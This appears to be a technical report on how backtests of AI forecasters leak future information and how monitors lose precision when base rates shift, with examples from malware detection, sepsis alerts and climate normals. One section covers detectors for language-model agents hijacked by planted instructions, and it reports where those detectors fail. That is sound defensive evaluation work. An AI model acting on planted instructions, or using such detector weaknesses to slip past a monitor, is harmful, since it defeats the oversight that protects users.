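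Sarkar and Vafa looked for this kind of indirect leak by comparing the risks that Llama 2 predicted for 2019 and for 2020. The share of answers that mentioned a pandemic or disease outbreak rose from 2.2% to 8.0%. The share that mentioned either of these or "supply chain" rose from 19.7% to 26.6%, which they read as a sign that the model also considered the pandemic's side effects more likely. But the share that mentioned supply chains without a pandemic or disease outbreak rose only from 17.5% to 18.6%, which could easily be chance with 1,000 answers a year.

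Jia's experiment provides better evidence. Jia gave 15 models monthly snapshots of economic data exactly as published at the time, asked for trading ideas, and measured how much more often the models predicted falls in crisis months, such as those of 2008, than in calm years. Adding the date to the data significantly widened this gap in all six models from the 2026 generation. When Jia attached a false date, the models' pessimism tended to match the date instead of the data. To behave like this, a model only needs to have learned that markets were falling at the time, not any particular price.

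Removing knowledge from a model can cause the opposite error, making a backtest understate the model's skill. *Divergence Decoding* (2026), which presents a method for doing this as the model generates text, warns that removing too much could push the probability of an event below what people expected at the time. If a recession had a 20% chance and the altered model gave it 5%, the model's expected skill would be −0.14, worse than forecasting the base rate.

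### Models trained only on older text

The most direct way to stop training leaks is to train a model only on text from before the forecast date. *DatedGPT* (2026) did this for a series of cutoff years and checked the results with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For the model with a 2020 cutoff, perplexity rose steadily on text from after that year, as expected if no later text had slipped into the training data.

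These models are far weaker than the ones that evaluators usually want to test. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes versions with up to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens (word fragments), that approach two small, older models, Gemma-3-4B and the original LLaMA-7B, on common-sense reasoning. Qian and colleagues tested three other families with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and found about chance accuracy (25 to 30%) on financial facts from both before and after the cutoff. Tests of models with so little knowledge can't show how a strong model with a strict cutoff would forecast.

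Chronologically consistent models can still help measure leakage. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) suggests comparing such a model with an ordinary one of similar size. The difference in their results roughly shows how much later knowledge adds, although other differences in training could contribute.

A strict date limit on training text doesn't keep out later information if someone chose the text with hindsight. Sarkar and Vafa imagine a collection of old news about companies that still exist today. Small companies are more likely than large ones to close after a bad year, so the collection would leave out many of the small companies that did badly. A model trained on it would learn the wrong base rate and overestimate how well small companies do, even if every article met the date limit.

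### Web search with a date filter

Most AI forecasters search the web, so a backtest also has to exclude later pages, usually by setting a search engine's date filter to the forecast date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this method on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. For each question, they ran 10 to 20 searches limited to dates before it opened and fetched about 100 pages. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, then graded how much each page revealed.

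| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one major leak | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

On 134 pages that people also graded, the model gave the same grade 76% of the time, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways in which later information gets past the filter. A website may update an old page, as with a missile database from 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. An old article may have a box of links to recent news. The date on a page may be wrong. One page, supposedly last updated in 2020, mentioned that Finland joined NATO in 2023. Finally, a page can reveal an answer by omission. A forecaster asked whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024 could infer the answer from a timeline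 of their conflict that runs to 2025 and includes no war.

The paper measured the effect on scores by having gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions that opened in 2025, after its cutoff. The model's Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with only leak-free pages and 0.108 with only pages that contained major leaks. (The paper's abstract gives the last two as 0.24 and 0.10.) Without leaks, search gave almost no benefit on these questions.

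The average effect on an ordinary backtest is probably smaller. All 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, whereas only 41% of the questions in Google's full set did. If those 41% gained 0.134 and the rest gained nothing, the average score would improve by about 0.055. A real system might also overlook the leaks, which would be mixed in with many harmless pages (about five among more than seventy for these questions). Leaving out every page with a trace of later information may also remove some of the best sources, so the leak-free score could understate how well a system can forecast using search without leaks.

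Leaks are also more common for older questions. On Google, 46% of pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025, presumably because websites have had longer to update the older pages. A forecaster with constant skill would therefore seem to get worse from 2021 to 2025, and an evaluator could easily mistake this for a change in the base rate or for the model becoming outdated.

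Even if every page were unchanged since the forecast date, the selection of pages a search returns could leak information about later events. Search engines rank old pages with today's software, which reflects what became important later. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020 and got pages about US politics, although the date had no special link to politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology. As a comparison, a search for "June 18", the date of the Battle of Waterloo, returned no mention of the battle.

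A forecaster who sees these results may conclude that a virus outbreak in Wuhan is worth worrying about, even if no page contains information about the future. Later base rates can also leak this way, and checking the content of pages can't prevent it. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages with simple word counts or an older language model, but admit that the results might be much worse.

Murphy measured how much unrestricted access to pages published after the forecast date would help BLF. Its Brier Index on market questions rose by 14.0 points, to 91.1. But this version also had the market price, which alone added 7.1 points, so the later pages account for only about half of the gain. Adding them to the price reduced the Brier score from about 0.025 to 0.008.

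### Questions chosen with hindsight

Backtests can only use questions whose answers are known, and this requirement can give answers away. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question asking whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. An evaluator in 2025 could use this question because she died in 2022. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 can infer that the answer is No, because the question would still be open if she were alive.

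The same selection changes the base rate. Suppose a website has 100 questions about whether various events will happen within ten years, and two of the events happen each year. The true base rate is 20%. After one year, an evaluator who keeps only the resolved questions will have two, and both answers will be Yes.

Paleka and colleagues found this problem in two published datasets. Halawi and colleagues used questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including one about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could have resolved so early only if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of their questions had resolved early in this way, so answering them required no forecasting. In a dataset by Tao and colleagues, the share was at least 10%.

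These shares are large enough to change scores noticeably. If 30% of the other questions resolve Yes and a tenth of the test consists of early resolutions that are all Yes, the overall base rate rises to 37%. A forecaster who gives the early-resolving questions a 30% chance has a squared error of 0.49 on each, while one who recognizes that they all resolve Yes and gives them 100% has no error. The difference in their average Brier scores is 0.049, or 0.019 if early resolutions make up 3.8% of the test.

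The wording of questions written from later news reports can also give away the answer. One question in a dataset by Dai and colleagues is whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would ask unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are overly specific in this way, although they call this judgment subjective.

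They tested for such clues by training a small language model from 2021 on some of the questions and their answers, then testing it on later questions with no news articles or other background. In the main text, they report accuracy of over 80% on the yes-or-no questions by Dai and colleagues, while in the appendix they report up to 80% on the dataset's four-option questions, where guessing gets 25%. The yes-or-no questions had equal numbers of Yes and No answers, so the model couldn't succeed just by learning the base rate. The model got only 55% right on questions from Metaculus and 59% on those from Manifold.

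Dai and colleagues had tried to balance their questions by adding altered versions with the opposite answer. This can correct the base rate but doesn't make the questions less specific. Paleka and colleagues also generated new four-option questions with a more recent model and better instructions. On these, the small model's accuracy fell to 55%, more than twice the 25% expected from guessing.

Evaluators can solve the problem of early resolutions by using a question only if they could already have checked every possible answer. For a question about whether something will happen by a certain date, this means waiting until the date has passed, even if the event happens earlier. In the example with 100 questions, none would be usable after one year, but all would be after ten, and the base rate would be the correct 20%.

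### What each defence costs

No single defence for backtests covers all three routes, and each has a cost.

| Defence | What it protects against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of several months after the cutoff | Most training leaks | Fewer questions, and only recent ones |
| Model trained only on older text | Training leaks, unless someone chose the text with hindsight | Much weaker models |
| Date filter plus a check of each page | Most later information on pages, but not in their ranking | Some leaks remain, and useful pages disappear |
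| Pages saved before the outcome | Later changes to pages | Someone must save them in advance |
| Only questions whose every outcome could already be checked | Early resolutions | Few questions about the distant future |
| Live test | All three routes | Months of waiting, and no second attempt |

Leaving a gap between a model's knowledge cutoff and the first test question means there are few events on which to test new models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and measurements put the end of its knowledge in June. With a three-month gap, a backtest in early December could cover only about three months of events. An evaluator who wants to compare several models on the same questions also has to start from the latest cutoff among them.

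Using the release date is stricter, because most developers don't change a model's weights after releasing it. But new information can still enter through the instructions a company adds to its chatbot. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the instructions for Anthropic's Claude mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* describes how the forecasting company saves web pages while the outcome is still unknown, so that forecasting systems can later search them without using the live web. Its AI agents collect 10,000 to 20,000 web addresses for each question, or about 15 million for its latest set of 1,500 questions. Nobody can create such an archive after the event. El Lahib and colleagues also note that FutureSearch's published system still used live Google search to rank the saved pages. The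 archive therefore excludes later edits, but the ranking may still reflect later ideas of what was important.

Layered filters take fewer resources and work for older questions. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses a question only if the forecast date falls after the model's stated cutoff and before the outcome. It limits searches by date, and a second language model checks each result for information from after the forecast date. This checker never sees the question or the answer, so it can't pass on hints. An audit found leaks in only 1.37% of the results that passed the filters.

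Even this small share can affect many forecasts. A system in their test can see up to 20 results per question. If leaks were spread evenly, about 24% of forecasts using all 20 would include at least one leak. The true share is probably lower because leaks tend to cluster on certain questions, and many would reveal little. Ma and colleagues also allow searches up to the day before the answer becomes known, so their results provide little evidence about forecasts made months ahead.

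Murphy adds two more safeguards to the date filter and leak checker. BLF's tools for retrieving statistics return no data from after the forecast date, and the system can't open the websites that settle the questions. The reported leakage is 1.5%. If leaks revealed the outcomes of 1.5% of questions, and those questions were of average difficulty, they would explain less than 0.001 of BLF's lead of about 0.012 over the market price. But leaks may be more common for surprising outcomes, which get more news coverage, and knowing the answer helps most on those questions.

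Live tests, such as those on ForecastBench and Metaculus, avoid all of these problems because the outcomes don't exist yet. But a developer who changes a system every week can't wait months to find out whether each change helped. They also can't run a new version on the old questions once the answers are public, so they would have to compare results from different periods, when base rates may differ. A backtest lets them test every version on the same questions, which is a good reason to keep using backtests during development, even if some leaks remain.

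Leaks can still distort a comparison between versions if one version benefits more than the other. For example, a version that searches more thoroughly will find more pages that reveal the answer. Developers can check for this by repeating the comparison without search or on saved pages. Paleka and colleagues recommend a live test, ideally with bets on prediction markets, before anyone makes claims about a finished system.

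A live test usually covers only one period, though. FutureSearch reports that a simulated portfolio based on forecasts from August 2025 gained 26.6% by May 2026, compared with 16.9% for the S&P 500. Later information can't have influenced forecasts recorded in advance, but nine months in one market are little evidence of how the system would perform when conditions change.

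## Alarms when true events become rarer or more common

A live test protects against leaks, but it doesn't stop the base rate from changing while a monitor is in use. If the events become rarer, a larger share of the alarms will be false, even if the monitor works exactly as well as before. Suppose that its hit rate is *H*, its false alarm rate is *F* and the base rate is *b*. True alarms then make up *bH* of all cases and false alarms make up (1−*b*)*F*, so

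precision = *bH* / [*bH* + (1−*b*)*F*].

The table applies this to a monitor that checks one million cases a day and has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%.

| Base rate | Events | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |

When the base rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the monitor still raises about 10,000 false alarms a day, because nearly all cases are non-events either way. It also still catches 90% of events, but the people who check the alarms would find that only one in twelve is true, compared with almost half before, and might conclude that the monitor had broken. To bring precision back to 48% without missing more events, its developers would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.1%.

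The formula is simpler in odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability of a non-event:

odds that an alarm is true = [*b*/(1−*b*)] × [*H*/*F*].

For this monitor, *H*/*F* is 90, so an alarm always multiplies the odds of an event by 90. If the odds start at 1 to 999, an alarm raises them to only about 1 to 11.

### Test sets with too many events

Researchers often add extra events to a test set because a realistic sample would contain too few to measure the hit rate. In a test set where half of the cases are events, the monitor in the table would have a precision of 99%.

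This is common in tests of monitors for AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as email and web browsers. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in text that it reads. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or misbehaving agents. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, depending on the evaluation, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

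They then tested several detectors themselves, on artificial sessions from the AgentDrift benchmark and recorded sessions from the AgentDojo benchmark. They used the hit and false alarm rates to calculate what the precision would be if 2% of sessions contained a successful attack.

| Detector | Benchmark | AUC | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
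| Logistic regression | AgentDrift | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 8% |
| Sequence model | AgentDrift | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 0.930 | 90% | 17% | 10% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 0.934 | 88% | 4% | 32% |

About half of the AgentDrift test sessions contain attacks, so the logistic regression's precision on the test set is about 80%, ten times its precision at a 2% attack rate. The two versions of AlignmentCheck, published instructions for using a language model as a monitor, have almost the same AUC, but one has over three times the precision of the other. This is because precision depends on the false alarm rate at the chosen threshold, while the AUC covers all thresholds. The 2% rate is an assumption, since nobody knows how often attacks succeed in practice.

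The same gap appears in hospital data where the base rate was measured. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* covers 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model had an AUC of 0.86, but only 14.5% of its alerts were true.

Some newer benchmarks allow for rare events. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) notes that misuse is rare in the real world but not in a benchmark built to study it. It therefore reports the hit rate at a false alarm rate below 10% instead of the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and hit rate *H* as 2*PH*/(*P*+*H*). In the example above, the F1 score drops from 0.62 to 0.15 when the base rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. The paper's measure doesn't depend on the base rate, but it is a poor guide to the workload.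 At a false alarm rate of 10% and a base rate of 1%, even a monitor that caught every event would have a precision of only 9%.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) reports precision at a base rate of 8%. The true rate of harmful model behaviour is unknown, so the paper uses an estimate of the share of queries that are malicious. To count as informative, a monitor must miss at most 25% of events and have a precision of at least 70%. A monitor that only just met both conditions would have a false alarm rate of about 2.8%. If the true base rate were 1%, its precision would be 21%.

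### Why the AUC may not stay constant

The AUC compares the scores of events with those of non-events, so it stays the same under label shift, when only the share of events changes. It can change if the cases also change in other ways. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of the tools that agents had used, as if all the tools were new, the sequence model's AUC fell from 0.936 to 0.674 and its false alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 74%, although the share of attacks stayed the same.

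A change in the mix of non-events alone can also alter precision. Some of the harmless AgentDrift sessions are "hard negatives", which are easy to mistake for attacks. The logistic regression flagged 39% of these and 12% of ordinary harmless sessions. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 12% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 4% if they were all hard negatives. Evaluators should report which kinds of non-events they used, and ideally the false alarm rate for each kind.

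### Correcting probabilities for a new base rate

If a monitor produces probabilities, its operator can adjust them to a new base rate without retraining:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate / odds of the old base rate).

Suppose a monitor trained at a base rate of 1% gives a case a 50% chance of being an event, or odds of 1. If the base rate falls to 0.1%, the base-rate odds fall from 1/99 to 1/999, so the operator multiplies the case's odds by 99/999, or about 0.1. The corrected probability is 9%. If the base rate had risen to 5% instead, the corrected probability would be 84%.

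Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker derive this formula from Bayes' theorem in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002). The formula requires label shift and probabilities that were accurate at the old base rate. Their main example is a medical study that recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people. A model trained on such data will greatly overestimate the risk for ordinary patients unless someone corrects its outputs.

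The correction leaves the order of the cases unchanged, so it can't make a monitor better at telling events from non-events. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever the probability exceeds 50%, correcting for a lower base rate will produce fewer alarms and higher precision, but the monitor will also miss more events. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed event is compared with a false alarm.

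### Estimating the new base rate without labels

The operator often doesn't know the new base rate, because nobody has yet checked which of the new cases are events. Under label shift, the share of cases that set off an alarm is enough to estimate it. If that share is *a*, then *a* = *bH* + (1−*b*)*F*, and therefore

*b* = (*a* − *F*) / (*H* − *F*).

After the base rate falls in the example with a million cases, the monitor raises 10,890 alarms a day, an alarm share of 1.089%. The formula gives (1.089 − 1)/(90 − 1), or 0.1%, which is the correct base rate.

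The formula also applies to the pneumonia detector that flagged 0.1% of patients in August and 5% in January. Suppose the detector catches 60% of pneumonia cases and flags 0.04% of healthy patients, which fits the August figures, when 0.1% of patients had pneumonia. The pneumonia rate in January would then be 8.3%, well above the 5% of patients flagged.

Saerens and colleagues describe this as the standard method and give a version for any number of classes. Lipton and colleagues, who call it black-box shift estimation, prove that the estimate approaches the true rates as the amount of data grows. The method works even if the detector is biased or gives inaccurate probabilities. It assumes label shift and requires training data that include every class found in the new data. With two classes, the detector's hit rate must also differ from its false alarm rate, and the estimate becomes less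 precise as the two rates get closer.

When events are rare, a small error in the false alarm rate causes a large relative error in the estimated base rate. If an operator assumes a false alarm rate of 1% but it is actually 1.1%, the formula gives a base rate of 0.21% when the true value is 0.1%. Even an operator who measures the false alarm rate on 100,000 labelled non-events will know it only to within about 0.06 percentage points, which alone makes the estimated base rate uncertain by about 0.07 points.

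Saerens and colleagues propose a method that uses the probabilities instead of the alarms:

1. Start with the old base rate.
2. Correct every new case's probability with the odds formula.
3. Take the average of the corrected probabilities as the new base rate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, always correcting the original probabilities, until the rate stops changing.

Suppose a model trained at a base rate of 50% gives 30 new cases an 80% chance and 70 cases a 20% chance. The average is 38%. Correcting the probabilities to a base rate of 38% lowers the average to 31%, and repeating the correction with 31% lowers it to 26%. The estimate eventually settles at 16.7%, which is also what the alarm formula gives if the 30 high-probability cases are the alarms.

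Both methods were tested on artificial data. A small neural network learned from 500 cases of each class, then classified sets of 1,000 cases with different base rates. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| True base rate | Estimate from repeated correction | Estimate from the alarm share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 24.2% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% |

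Both estimates are too close to the old rate of 50%. For the alarm share, a likely reason is that the researchers measured the network's errors on its own training data, which makes the network look more accurate than it is. Lipton and colleagues use separate data for this step. Even so, when the true base rate was 10%, repeated correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved by correcting with the true rate.

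### When the events themselves change

In that test, and in image experiments by Lipton and colleagues, the researchers changed only the share of each class, so label shift held by design. In real use, new kinds of events may appear that look different from the old ones.

Suppose that the base rate in the million-case example doubles from 1% to 2% because of a new kind of event, and that the monitor catches only 10% of the new kind. The monitor raises 19,800 alarms a day, up from 18,900. The formula gives a base rate of 1.1%, so it misses nearly all of the increase. Precision rises from 48% to 51%, while the overall hit rate drops from 90% to 50%. The method of repeated correction can go wrong in the same way, because it also assumes that events look the same as before.

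In an extreme case from the experiments by Abbasi and colleagues, a detector that reads the full text of a session had an AUC of 0.999 on AgentDrift but only 0.520 on AgentDojo, where it raised no alarms. The formula would therefore put the attack rate on AgentDojo at zero, although 85% of the sessions contained successful attacks. The detector could recognize AgentDrift's attacks from text left over from the way the dataset was generated, so it had learned nothing useful about attacks elsewhere.

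Operators can partly check for this without labels. Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the old labelled cases to match the estimated base rate, then comparing them with the new cases. Under label shift, the two sets should differ only by chance. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* proposes a more flexible correction, which divides each class into several kinds and lets the share of each kind change. That would help if a known kind of attack became more common, but not if a new kind appeared.

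The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital alert system, shows how hard it can be to interpret a change in alarms. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared its alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, but alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

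Wong and colleagues suggest that the share rose because hospitals cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker. Cancellations alone could have raised the share to at most 14%, even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert. The rest of the increase must have come from new patients or from changes in those who were already there.

The study did not measure accuracy, so it is unclear how many of the extra alerts were true. We can't work this out from the base-rate formula either, because COVID-19 had brought a new kind of sepsis. In *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023) found this new kind in 1.5% of 431,017 admissions to five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022. Its death rate fell from 33.4% to 14.9% over that period, while the rate for presumed bacterial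 sepsis stayed at about 14.5%. Wong and colleagues note that many hospital procedures for sepsis are designed for bacterial infections. Even a correct alert might therefore have prompted the wrong response.

### Malware detectors over time

Android malware (malicious apps) provides some of the longest records of how detectors age. Researchers had reported F1 scores of up to 0.99 for detecting it. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that such results were inflated because researchers often used unrealistic shares of malware and trained detectors on data from the same period as the test data or later.

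In an extended version, also called *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) used 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. A detector called Drebin had an F1 score of 0.85 when its training and test apps came from the same five years. When they trained it only on apps from 2014 and tested it on the next 48 months, its F1 score averaged 0.50 and its hit rate averaged 39%. They kept malware at about 10% of the apps in every month, so a changing base rate can't explain much of this decline.

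They also measured the effect of the base rate separately, by removing harmless apps from the test set. One version of a neural network called DeepDrebin had an F1 score of 0.39 when 10% of the test apps were malware and 0.84 when 90% were.

The successors to *TESSERACT* cover more years but mix the two effects. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) collected about a million apps from 2013 to 2025 and trained detectors on the first two years. The best detector's F1 score was 97% on apps from those years and averaged 47% on apps from 2018 to 2025. But the share of malware in the data also fell, from 51% in 2013 to 1.6% in 2024 and 0.05% in 2025.

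The published error rates let us estimate how much of the decline came from the base rate. If the detector had kept its original hit rate of 98% and false alarm rate of 2.7%, its F1 score would have been about 55% in 2024 and 4% in 2025, and would have averaged about 80% from 2018 to 2025. The changing share of malware could therefore account for roughly a third of the drop from 97% to 47%. The rest reflects a real decline, since the detector's hit rate fell to 36%.

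An AI malware detector may lose accuracy more slowly if it doesn't learn from a fixed set of old apps. *Moirae* (2026) compares detectors trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 with a system of AI agents that had no training on the task. One trained detector's accuracy fell from 92% on apps from 2017 to 62% on apps from 2021, while the agents' accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92%. The agents' hit rate still fell to about 77% on apps from 2021. The comparison may favour the agents, because their language models have probably learned from material published after 2021, including reports about malware from the test years.

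### Missing and late labels

These studies could measure hit rates because every app had a label. In real use, most cases are never labeled. *DRMD* (2025) cites estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to the Google Play store, while an average company can review only about 80 by hand.

If people review only the alarms, they can measure precision but not the hit rate. At a base rate of 0.1%, the monitor with a million cases a day misses 100 events among the 989,110 cases without an alarm. Reviewers who picked these cases at random would need to check about 99,000 of them to find ten missed events, which would take more than three years at 80 a day. They could find missed events sooner by checking more of the cases just below the alarm threshold, provided that they correct for this uneven sampling when estimating the total. They should still check some cases with low scores,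 because a new kind of event may not look suspicious.

Labels from alarms also distort retraining. In the example, 8% to 48% of alarms are events, depending on the base rate, so a model trained only on those cases would greatly overestimate how common events are. The odds formula can't fully correct this because Saerens and colleagues assume that researchers chose the training cases only by class, but here the choice depended on what the cases looked like.

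Late labels can make a stable monitor seem to be failing. A cardholder, for example, may take weeks to notice a fraudulent payment. Suppose the base rate stays at 1%, but people confirm only half of the events within a month. If evaluators count every unconfirmed case as a non-event, the latest month's precision will appear to be 24% instead of 48%. Evaluators can compare months more fairly if they allow the same amount of time for labels to arrive for each month's cases. The low malware share in the *LAMDA* data for 2025 may be partly due to such a delay, because an app counts as malware only once at least four antivirus programs have flagged it.

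### Alarms that prevent events

A useful alarm can also change the outcome. Suppose that the monitor predicts machine failures at a base rate of 1%, and that engineers prevent half of the failures it warns about. Of 10,000 machines that would have failed, 4,500 still fail after a warning and 1,000 fail without one, for a total of 5,500. The observed base rate drops to 0.55%, and the monitor's hit rate appears to fall from 90% to 82% and its precision from 48% to 24%. If the engineers prevented every failure they were warned about, the measured hit rate and precision would both be zero.

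The size of this effect in hospitals is unclear. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combines 18 studies and reports that patients' risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system. If the alerts caused all of that reduction, the base rate for a model that predicts deaths would fall by about a fifth once the model was in use. But other changes in care could explain some of the difference, and Wong and colleagues wrote in 2021 that such systems had not been shown to improve outcomes reliably. The effect matters less for models that predict sepsis itself, because patients who recover after treatment still count as having had it.

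Evaluators can measure a monitor without this feedback by recording its alarms before launch without showing them to anyone. After launch, they could withhold a random sample of alarms and see what happens, but this would be unacceptable where a missed warning could kill someone. They could instead introduce the system at different times in different hospitals and compare the outcomes.

### Regular retraining

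Frequent retraining helps, but a monitor's performance can still decline. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that retrains a malware detector every month with labels for 400 new apps. For detectors that examine an app's code and permissions without running it, the F1 score was 96% in 2014, 87% in 2016 and 2017, and 71% from 2018 to 2025. The best such detector without retraining averaged 36% in the last period.

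But even monthly retraining didn't prevent a large decline, although changes in the share of malware could explain some of it. The choice of method also matters. With the same number of labels, another method, CADE, scored only 21% in the last period, worse than detectors with no retraining.

Retraining also depends on labels, which can be missing, late or altered by earlier alarms. If engineers prevent most of the failures they are warned about, the new training data will include many machines that showed clear warning signs but kept running. A model trained on these data may learn to ignore the signs unless its developers record which machines the engineers repaired.

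Retraining also doesn't fix the low precision that results when events are rare. If the new version has the same hit rate and false alarm rate as the old one, its precision at a base rate of 0.1% is still 8%. The operator can raise precision by running every alarm through a second detector. If that detector has the same error rates and the two make independent mistakes, precision rises to 89% while the hit rate falls to 81%. Real detectors often make mistakes on the same cases, so the gain would usually be smaller.

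A newly trained monitor's probabilities reflect the base rate in its training data, which may be months old. Between retrainings, operators can estimate the current rate from recent alarms and correct the probabilities. Lipton and colleagues warn that correcting when nothing has changed can make a classifier worse, so they suggest testing for a shift first. They also note that using data from a longer recent period makes the estimate more precise but less current.

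## How climate scientists and hydrologists estimate a moving normal

Anyone who estimates a current rate or average from past data has to choose between a more precise estimate and a more current one. Climate scientists have studied this choice for decades, mostly for temperature. Hydrologists disagree about a harder version, which involves floods so rare that they may not have happened yet.

### The 30-year normal

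The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, defines a standard normal as the average over a 30-year period whose last year ends in 0. The current period is 1991 to 2020, and NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, reports that 141 countries and territories submitted data for it. According to the WMO's *Guidelines on the Calculation of Climate Normals* (2017), 30 years became the standard mainly because only 30 years of data were available when the recommendation was first made.

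People use climate normals both as a baseline for measuring anomalies and as a guide to the weather they can expect soon. In a stable climate, the same 30 years of data can serve both purposes, but when there is a trend, the purposes conflict. The baseline should stay fixed, because changing it can reclassify a warmer-than-average year as colder than average, while predictions for next year should use the most recent data. WMO therefore keeps two sets of normals. It updates the standard set every ten years and retains the 1961 to 1990 set for measuring long-term climate change. WMO acknowledges in its guidelines that yearly updates would give better predictions, but considers them impractical for many countries.

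Like the climatology in WeatherBench 2, the official normal for a steadily warming climate matches conditions in the middle of its reference period. For 1991–2020, that is the start of 2006. If the climate warms by 0.03°C a year, this normal is about 0.6°C too cold for 2026. The gap is larger in Switzerland, where MeteoSwiss, the national weather service, estimates that the climate in 2024 was about 1°C warmer than the 1991–2020 average.

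Such errors can be expensive. Livezey and Hanser (2013), in *Redefining Normal Temperatures*, describe a gas company that forecasts its sales using a normal temperature that is too low. The company overestimates how much gas it will sell for heating, so its price per unit is too low and it earns less than its regulator intended.

### How long the averaging period should be

Suppose that the normal rises by β each year and that each year's temperature differs from it by independent noise with standard deviation σ. A forecaster uses the average of the last *k* years as an estimate of next year's normal. This estimate has two sources of error. The noise in the average has a variance of σ²/*k*, which shrinks as *k* grows. The average also lags behind, because the middle of the last *k* years is (*k*+1)/2 years before next year. The estimate is therefore too low by β(*k*+1)/2 on average, and this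 error grows with *k*. The expected squared error is

σ²/*k* + β²(*k*+1)²/4.

Suppose the trend is 0.03°C a year and the year-to-year noise has a standard deviation of 0.5°C. In a 30-year average, noise adds 0.008 to the mean squared error and lag adds 0.216, for a total of about 0.22. In an eight-year average, noise adds 0.031 and lag adds 0.018, for a total of about 0.05, the lowest for any whole number of years. Switching from 30 years to eight reduces the typical error from 0.47°C to 0.22°C.

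Setting the derivative to zero gives the best *k* for any trend and noise:

*k*²(*k*+1) = 2σ²/β².

The best period is thus roughly the cube root of 2σ²/β². It is about 37% shorter if the trend doubles and about 59% longer if the noise doubles.

The exact length of the period matters little near the optimum. In the example, any period from five to 12 years has a squared error below 0.06. The squared error of a forecast of next year's actual temperature also includes the noise variance of 0.25, because that year will differ from normal. The total is about 0.30 for eight years, 0.31 for five or 12, and 0.47 for 30.

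Averaging over fewer years adds little error even if there is no trend. The squared error of the forecast is then σ²(1 + 1/*k*), so using ten years instead of 30 makes the typical error only about 3% larger. This fits a finding in the WMO guidelines that, for most averages and totals, 10 to 12 years of data predict about as well as 30. The guidelines exclude extremes and percentiles from this finding because they need much more data. For example, most 30-year records are too short for a stable estimate of the rainfall level that only one year in 20 falls below.

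Livezey and colleagues derive a more general formula, which also covers forecasts further ahead and noise that is correlated from one year to the next. If *g* is the correlation between neighbouring years and τ is the number of years ahead, the squared error in units of σ² is

(1+*g*) / [1+*g*+(*k*−1)(1−*g*)] + (β/σ)² [(*k*−1)/2 + τ]².

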